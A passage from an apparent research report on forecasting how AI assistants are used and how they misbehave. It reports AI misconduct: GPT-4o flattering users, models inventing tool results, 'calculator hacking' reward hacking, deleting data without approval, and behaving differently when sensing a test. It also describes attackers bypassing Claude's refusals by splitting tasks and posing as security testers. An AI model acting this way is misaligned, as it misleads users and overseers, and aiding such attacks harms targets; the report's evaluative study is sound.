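For the developers' view, they collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had not answered the template's request for risk information. After removing duplicates, they had 2,672 cards with unique risk sections, which yielded 2,863 distinct risks. For the researchers' view, they used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 research and industry frameworks. For actual harms, they used the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025.

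| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content, or technical failure | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The developers' column counts all 37,401 mentions of a risk, including copies. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of these mentions and 27% of incidents, while technical failures made up 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents, so developers were worried about real problems. They paid far less attention to malicious use, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

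Both groups mentioned malicious use, so fraud was not missing from their lists. If the attention a risk receives reflects how common people expect it to be, the finding shows that the frequency of fraud was misjudged, but that is a large assumption. A developer who warns about biased training data is not estimating how often it will hurt anyone. The shares must also add up to 100%, so a developer who writes more about bias lowers the share for fraud without expecting less fraud.

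The data also cover all kinds of AI. The incidents include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and an image search for "CEO" in which the first woman shown was a Barbie doll. The developer of a program that labels text has no reason to warn about either, or about deepfakes. Incident records also depend on what journalists cover, and journalists are more likely to report a deepfake scam than office workers slowly losing a skill. Rao and colleagues see researchers' interest in slow, society-wide harms as forward-looking, because such harms take longer to appear and to reach the news. That may be right, but the same figures would result if researchers overestimated those harms.

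A language model sorted the risks, and its labels matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 50. The difference between 10% and 13% for misinformation could easily be noise, but the difference between 4% and 22% for malicious use is too large to dismiss as noise.

The wording of the cards is perhaps more revealing than the shares. One card for a video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", without saying who would use the faces, for what, or against whom. Rao and colleagues recommend that every description of a risk at least state the situation in which harm might occur. The developer of a model that anyone can download often does not know that situation, which may explain why so many cards describe only the model.

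### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April and took about a day to restore the previous version.

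OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

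The update then went through four kinds of checks. Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. A small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one, and they seemed to like it. Finally, staff who knew the company's standards well talked to the model. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over its testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

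The sycophancy was unexpected behaviour in a known use, since people were talking to ChatGPT much as they had the week before. OpenAI had discussed this risk, and its written principles for models discouraged sycophancy, but it had no release test that measured it. The company already knew about the problem, so considering more scenarios would not have helped.

The A/B test is the most troubling part of the account. Releasing a product to a few people first is a standard way to find faults before they affect many people, but this test measured whether users approved of the answers, and users tend to approve of flattery. A larger test with the same measure would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

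OpenAI misjudged how often people would ask ChatGPT for personal advice, which made the model's excessive praise more harmful. The company wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Excessive praise for a poem does little damage, but someone praised for a plan to resign tomorrow could lose their income. OpenAI published its account within a week and gave no figures for how often the model flattered people or how many it harmed, so the size of either mistake is unknown.

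Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) later measured the same behaviour in the company's own models. It started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. Roughly 6% of these were requests for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those requests overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was also higher when the user pushed back, at 18% compared with 9% when they did not. A test that reported only the average would not have shown these differences.

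Anthropic used the patterns it found to write training scenarios about relationships. In a deliberately difficult test, its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios, because other things changed between the two models.

### What people do with chatbots, and what the tests covered

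Researchers now have fairly detailed data on ordinary use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations on consumer plans up to July 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports that 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to do something, and 11% did neither, for instance because the user was reflecting or playing.

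More intimate uses were rare. According to the United Nations University, the study found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were for games and role-play, compared with 4.2% for programming. Anthropic's figures for Claude in June 2025 were similar. BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship* reports that people sought emotional support or personal advice in 2.9% of conversations, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

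The safety tests of the same period covered rather different ground. A system card is the document in which a provider reports such tests, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for 13 categories of prohibited content. Eleven of these tests existed when the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model launched. They covered hate, harassment, extremism, sexual content, personal data, illegal activity and self-harm. The addendum also reports attempts to bypass the model's restrictions, tests with images, and about 4,000 short factual questions, 46% of which the August version answered correctly. None of these measures whether the model gives sound practical guidance, one of the three most common uses. (OpenAI did test health answers and general usefulness separately.)

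This mismatch can be reasonable, because a provider should test a rare use that could kill someone more thoroughly than a common use that could do only minor harm. The tests are at fault only if they miss a use whose expected harm (its frequency times the chance and severity of harm) is large, as may be true of emotional reliance.

### Emotional reliance

OpenAI uses the term "emotional reliance" for a pattern in which someone shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. It was already researching this before the GPT-4o update, but the research was not yet part of its release process. It launched GPT-5 in August 2025, still without a standard test for emotional reliance. It must have had some way of judging it, though, because it reported meaningful improvements over GPT-4o.

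OpenAI created the missing test for an update released on 3 October, then also ran it on the August version. The August version scored 0.507, meaning that about half of its answers complied with OpenAI's policies, and the October version scored 0.976. On a second new test, for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the August version scored 0.273 and the October version scored 0.926.

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so an older model was likely to score low. The August version's score therefore does not mean that it failed half of the people who had become attached to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reports that clinicians who judged answers in difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with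 one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the sensitive topics they reviewed, which limits how precise any score can be.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. The company had reported 700 million weekly users that September, so 0.15% would be about a million people. These signs are not confirmed harms, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially.

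Such rare conversations are hard to count. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the messages that show attachment and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A million messages would include about 300 that show attachment. The classifier would catch 270 of them and wrongly flag nearly 10,000 other messages. OpenAI compares this difficulty to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

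The case belongs under misjudged frequency because OpenAI knew of the problem but treated it as less pressing than others. The fit is imperfect because the company never published how much emotional reliance it expected. By October, OpenAI had added emotional reliance to the standard tests for future models.

In the worked example, companionship reached 5% of the hypothetical assistant's conversations. If it had reached only 0.5%, roughly the upper limit that Anthropic reported for companionship and role-play, the total would have been about 42 harms a week, against a forecast of 32. An error of that size is still serious, but a provider could cover it with a moderate buffer. The figures for ChatGPT and Claude exclude apps designed for companionship, such as Replika, where the share is presumably far higher.

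### How quickly the mix of uses changes

A provider's accurate measurement of how people use its model may be out of date within a few months. Anthropic (2026) studied a week of Claude use in February 2026 and compared it with the previous November. Personal use had risen from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude's website and app, and coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%, according to PPC Land. Winter holidays at schools and universities caused some of the fall in coursework. An advertising campaign during the Super Bowl also brought in many new users. Over the same three months, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of the total, as The Decoder reported.

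Use also varies by day of the week. In June, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support and medical information. A trial that ran only from Monday to Friday would underestimate the uses that OpenAI had been slow to test.

New features also change what people use a model for. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that making, analysing and finding media grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image model in April 2026. People also try more kinds of task as they gain experience. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task and sent 50% more messages a day. A short trial with new users would therefore miss some of what they go on to do.

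All these changes are in how often people use AI for familiar purposes. Providers should be able to forecast some of them, because they know when they will release an image model or buy a Super Bowl advertisement, and when school holidays fall.

### Predicted misuse that happened, and harms that did not

Despite the surprises so far, some of the misuse that assessors predicted did happen. Cyberattacks, for example, are one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must assess. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

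The attackers chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was running defensive tests for a security firm. Claude then searched the targets' networks for valuable databases, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. It did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attack succeeded against a few targets. Claude sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as secret.

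Anthropic's tests had shown the cyber capabilities of AI models doubling in six months, and it had expected them to keep developing. It wrote that the speed at which they had done so at scale stood out. Anthropic had therefore listed the right use and foreseen the direction of change, and had misjudged only the pace, which is a mild form of misjudging frequency. The correct prediction did not prevent the attack, because the attackers disguised their purpose to get around the model's training against harmful requests.

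A prediction that helps prevent harm can look wrong when compared with incident records. Suppose a provider correctly forecasts 1,000 attempts a month to get help with malware and builds a filter that stops 990 of them. Someone who compares the forecast with the ten remaining cases would conclude that the provider had exaggerated a hundredfold. For the same reason, the small amount of propaganda that OpenAI found does not prove that its preparations were misplaced.

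Publication choices probably bias the evidence in the other direction, because a company has more reason to write about a surprise that embarrassed it in public, as OpenAI did in May 2025, than to announce that people used its model as expected. Bengio and colleagues report that individual cases of scams, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited.

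### What a fair test of forecasts would need

None of these comparisons starts from a numerical forecast of use recorded before release. A fair test would need one that states which uses it covers, what share each will have and by when. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues could show how far specialists had overestimated the novices because the specialists had given numerical forecasts beforehand. Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model also gives numbers that a provider can check later, but they cover the model's behaviour rather than new uses.

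A forecast can be checked against actual use only if both use the same definitions. Anthropic's figures of 2.9% for emotional support and personal advice in 2025 and 6% for personal guidance in 2026 don't show that such use doubled, because the later category includes careers and personal finance. Even within a single study, counting users instead of messages makes OpenAI's estimate of emotional reliance five times higher.

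A forecast should also be more accurate than assuming that nothing will change. When personal use of Claude rose from 35% to 42%, that assumption was wrong by seven percentage points. A forecast of 40% would have been useful, but a forecast of 50% would have been wrong by eight points, which is worse than assuming no change, even though it got the direction right.

To give credit for prevention, the provider would have to count attempts and blocked requests as well as completed harms. It would also need to sample more than consumer chat. OpenAI's public *Signals individual data* leaves out business accounts and Codex, and Anthropic notes that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more people now give Claude long tasks to carry out by itself. Transcripts also end when the user closes the window, so Anthropic cannot tell from them whether Claude's advice changed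 anyone's mind. A test of predicted harm would therefore have to include interviews or other follow-up.

Outsiders would need enough access to check the count. In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot with outside groups, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. The researchers write a fixed set of questions, and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. If the researchers wrote the questions before a model's release, they could use the answers to score a forecast. The arrangement is not fully independent, because Anthropic chose the groups and its own model reads the conversations.

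Unlisted uses are the hardest to score, because nobody can forecast the share of a use they have not thought of. A provider could instead forecast what share of conversations will fit none of its categories, much as Kaplan and Garrick reserve an "other" category for unknown scenarios. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, nine subjects covered 98% of the guidance conversations, leaving 2% for people to examine. If that remainder grew, the provider would have reason to look for a new use. The method could still miss companionship if the classifier put it under relationships.

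## How past conversations can forecast a new model's behaviour

A provider about to release a new version of its chat assistant already has a record of what people ask for. In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays these past conversations through the unreleased model and counts how often it misbehaves. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether these counts match how often the model misbehaves after release.

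Because the conversations are real, nobody has to list the uses first. If 5% of conversations with the old model are about companionship, a random sample of 200,000 will contain about 10,000 of them, even if the provider has never thought of that use. For the expected harm formula, the simulation takes the frequency of each use from the old model's record and measures how likely the new model is to misbehave. It does not measure how severe the resulting harm would be.

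### The five steps

The provider takes a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model and deletes everything that came after each message in its conversation. The new model then writes the next reply. Finally, an automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the provider is not yet tracking.

In the fourth step, the provider adds any new kinds of misbehaviour to its list, finalises the instructions that a grading model will follow, and records how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast. In the fifth step, after release, the provider runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the resulting rates with the forecast.

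The simulation produces only one new reply per conversation, so it cannot show how the user would have responded. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

### How the researchers tested it

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four "Thinking" models in the GPT-5 series (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4), which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search.

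Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The published results use the revised set, so they are not strictly forecasts made before the release, but the researchers could not have fitted them to the outcome. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast.

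The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test, built from difficult prompts from past conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The other assumed that every rate would match the previous model's.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The difficult prompts cover nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes to predict over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). When the researchers included the other categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

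Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Every model passed all the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller gap. But a test that every model passes is of little use for forecasting, and extremist content became more than five times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, about as often as a coin toss would be.

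The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
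|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, a difference well within chance (p = 0.66). It correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase the no-change assumption missed. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. These two results almost cancel out in the overall score.

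Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely moved between the two models, which favours the no-change assumption, while the simulation has biases that appear even when nothing changes. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This explanation is reasonable, but a provider cannot use it before release because it does not yet know which rates will change. OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors make it hard to tell whether a forecast increase is real. Still, a provider that assumes no change will never forecast an increase, so the assumption gives it no reason to delay a release.

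### Calculator hacking

The largest miss concerned a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to get rewarded in training without doing what its developers wanted.

The simulation discovered this fault but forecast its rate poorly. When the researchers simulated the release of GPT-5.1 in retrospect, they found that the automated audit would have caught the fault before any user encountered it. But the fault was fairly common, and it was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the traffic they studied, so the audit has passed only one test, which was not very hard.

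For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large drop when the rate more than tripled.

### Where the errors came from

This kind of forecast can fail because people ask the new model for different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate the two causes, the researchers also replayed conversations that people had with GPT-5.4. Any gap between the simulated replies and the real ones comes from differences in the environment, such as the software and tools. They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to old conversations with its simulated replies to new ones to measure the effect of changes in what users ask.

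The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the kind ChatGPT uses, and they have since corrected this.

This is evidence that some forecasts can be useful even when future uses are unknown. Changes in the mix of uses from one version of an established product to the next caused only moderate errors. Anthropic's data on Claude suggest the same, since the rise in personal use over three months would have made a fault confined to personal conversations only 1.2 times as common as before. The forecast for the hypothetical assistant was wrong by a factor of four because the earlier mix of uses included no companionship.

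However, the comparison measures changes in use only through their effect on 20 kinds of misbehaviour, so a new use that triggered none of the graders would not have counted as an error. The time span was also short, since the GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January and the GPT-5.4 conversations began on 12 March. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the method would work if models' capabilities changed suddenly.

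Rates varied from week to week even with the same model, and for the typical category they varied more than between one model and the next. Changes that OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. The researchers had sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent weeks might give better forecasts.

### Use in later releases

OpenAI has since used the method for several models. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the forecasts as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates. It therefore never properly completed the fifth step for GPT-5.5, the step that allows anyone to hold a provider to its forecast. The company said it would make such checks a priority.

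The revised simulation seems more accurate. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. The company now also compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so biases common to both cancel out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, this comparison forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged the rate low enough and released the model.

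Coding agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files, networks and other programs. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools, using a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a database of earlier tool responses. In a test with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a judge model was shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no such aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

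One forecast from these coding simulations was that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting stored data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI confirmed this when it monitored its employees' use of the model and found increases of a similar size. For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The company cautions that results from its own staff do not directly measure safety for outside customers.

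Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, which matters because a model may behave better when it knows. When GPT-5.2 was asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. The coding simulation of GPT-6 Astra was less convincing. The model's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

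### Whether outsiders can do the same

Outside researchers rarely have access to a provider's private conversations. WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024, could substitute for them. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to have their conversations published with identifying details removed. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

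Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. These results are surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old, and suggest that forecasting ordinary misbehaviour does not require data that exactly matches the current mix of uses.

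Some errors were much larger than the average. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use. But in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

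Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding it raised the average error of misalignment forecasts modestly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

Public chats can also be used to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Everyday chats may reveal something about behaviour when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on everyday faults. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge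 may favour OpenAI's models.

An outside group would still need access to a model before release to forecast its behaviour, and would then need the provider's real rates to check the forecast. OpenAI could validate WildChat only because it had those rates.

### What the sample leaves out

The main study covered only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. It left out business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, through which other companies build products on the models. It also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may well choose those settings for their most sensitive conversations. A council that wants to know how an assistant will handle benefit files would learn little from a forecast based on consumer chats without attachments.

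Past conversations also cannot contain uses that only a new capability makes possible. For example, a sample taken just before OpenAI released its new image model would have under-represented requests for media. Similarly, users will hardly ever have asked an assistant to buy anything before it could make purchases. The audit does not fill this gap because it looks for new faults in the model's replies to old requests.

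A provider's first product has no past conversations, so OpenAI could not have used the method for ChatGPT in November 2022. A new company today could use WildChat, a public record of short, general chats, for a general chat assistant, but those chats would be a poor guide to an app designed for companionship.

The forecast also depends on what the graders can recognise. The same graders measure the rates before and after release, so if they miss a fault both times, the forecast will look accurate. To detect misalignment, they rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there.

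Finally, a sample may not contain rare harms. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the rates. This would help with rare failures on familiar requests, but not with dangerous requests that nobody made to the old model, perhaps because it was not capable enough to be worth asking. A provider therefore still has to test directly whether the new model can help with biological weapons.

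## How assessment can be tied to each specific use

When past conversations are a poor guide to a council's own work, the council can carry out a use-conditioned assessment, which looks at one task done by certain staff with certain files. The resulting approval covers only the stated task, group of users, set of data and setting. If any of these changes, somebody has to assess the new combination.

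Conclusions about a single product can differ a lot from one task to another. Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot in a trial from October to December 2024. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that the quality and accuracy of the output varied significantly with the task.

### The operational design domain

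Engineers of automated cars already limit their claims to an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work properly. For a car, these might be motorways in clear weather, and a favourable assessment would then not extend to city streets or snow. Khlaaf draws on this practice in proposing an operational envelope for AI, and she calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. She points out that aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

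Her specification has five categories. The last column of the table shows her entries for a program that looks for skin cancer.

| Category | What the assessor states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Human health |
| People | Who uses the system, whose data it processes, what any human checker does | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system where the harm starts | Training data |
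| Protected characteristics | Race, age, disability and so on | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation has at stake, such as data, money or staff | Data |

In this example, the training data under-represent some groups of patients. The trigger is someone using the program on a patient whose skin is not white, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. The assessor rates the severity (here "critical") and the frequency ("probable"), chooses mitigations and then rates the risk again. Assessors must go through every category, including those where they see no risk.

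In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) describe a use by its purpose, capability, domain, deployer and the people it affects, and put the assessment of that use on a short card. They tested the card with 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public, who wrote emails for or against a proposed system. Participants with the card wrote better emails in less time than those with a full report.

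Even a complete specification does not supply the likelihoods needed to assess risk, and Khlaaf leaves estimating them outside the scope of her proposal. The comparison with cars also has a weakness. A car can use maps and sensors to check whether it is still on a motorway, but a chat window accepts both recipes and child-protection files, so someone has to notice when the user has left the specified domain.

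### The precedent in chemicals law

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, assigns responsibility for uses that a supplier has not assessed. The supplier of a substance assesses its "identified uses" and describes the conditions for safe use in an exposure scenario. For example, a solvent's supplier might cover use in closed tanks but not spraying. A firm that buys the solvent and wants to spray it is a "downstream user" with an unlisted use.

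Under *Article 37* of REACH, as reproduced on REACH Online, the firm can tell its supplier about the use in writing, with enough detail for an assessment. The supplier must normally assess the use before the next delivery or within a month, whichever is later. If the supplier cannot support the use for health or environmental reasons, it must explain why to the firm and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The firm may then have to change its practice, find another source or assess the use itself, according to the Chemical Industries Association. Under *Article 38*, also on REACH Online, a firm that does its own assessment must report the use to ECHA before starting or continuing it. The firm has twelve months from receiving the supplier's extended safety data sheet to finish the assessment, according to HSA's *Downstream Users*.

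Few firms have used this route. ECHA's *Overview on downstream user reports* counts 1,132 reports from 422 legal entities between May 2011 and December 2018. The most common reason for reporting was that the supplier had not covered a use even though the buyer had asked. The count may be low because suppliers cover most uses or because many buyers do not report theirs.

A chemical supplier knows its solvent, while the factory that buys it knows the spray booth where it will be used. Knowledge is similarly divided between an AI provider and a deployer. REACH also requires a supplier to justify refusing to support a customer's use. The AI Act is weaker here, because under Article 25 a provider that has clearly excluded high-risk uses does not have to help an employer that changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one.

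The comparison with chemicals does not hold when the product changes. A solvent has the same properties from one delivery to the next, but an AI assistant can gain functions overnight. *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues, 2024), a report on a trial at the Norwegian university NTNU, found that Microsoft switches on many new functions by default, so administrators have to find and turn off the ones they do not want.

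New uses of an AI assistant are also much easier to start than new uses of a chemical. Spraying a solvent takes equipment and a budget, so a manager will probably know about it, whereas an employee can start using an assistant for something new by typing one sentence. Finally, REACH exempts firms that use less than a tonne of a substance a year from the full assessment, which makes sense because using less usually means less exposure. AI has no equivalent threshold, since one bad summary of one file can do serious harm.

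### Assessments that already work by use

European data protection law requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation describes the processing and its purposes, judges whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks and chooses measures to reduce them. If the risk stays high despite these measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority, which can stop the processing.

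Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, whom it will affect and how it could harm them. They must also plan human oversight and a response if the harm occurs. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) found that 22 of the 25 high-risk conditions in Annex III also require a data protection assessment, and that the other three may. The Act lets a deployer build on the data protection assessment instead of repeating it.

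The US Office of Management and Budget took a similar approach in an April 2025 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact AI and assess its impact before using it. Whether a model is high-impact can therefore vary between offices, depending on how each one uses it.

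All three instruments ask what the organisation will do with the system. Public bodies that assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot found that hard to answer.

### What happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot works inside Microsoft programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and can draw on the files and messages that its user can open. In spring 2024, NTNU tested it on gathering material for a report, taking minutes and handling cases by email. NTNU's initial data protection assessment for the trial contained 22 questions that the team could not answer. For regular operation, the team looked into those questions and assessed the technology as a whole. It advised other organisations to assess their own uses.

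The Norwegian data protection authority, Datatilsynet, worked with NTNU on the project and published its conclusions in *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024). It praised the work but found that NTNU's general assessment did not meet the legal requirements because it did not cover specific processing for specific purposes. In its view, nobody can establish in general that Copilot complies with data protection law, so an organisation must assess each kind of processing, or each set of similar kinds. Datatilsynet concluded that Norwegian organisations could use Copilot, but "not for everyone and not for everything". NTNU chose to start with selected roles instead of the whole university.

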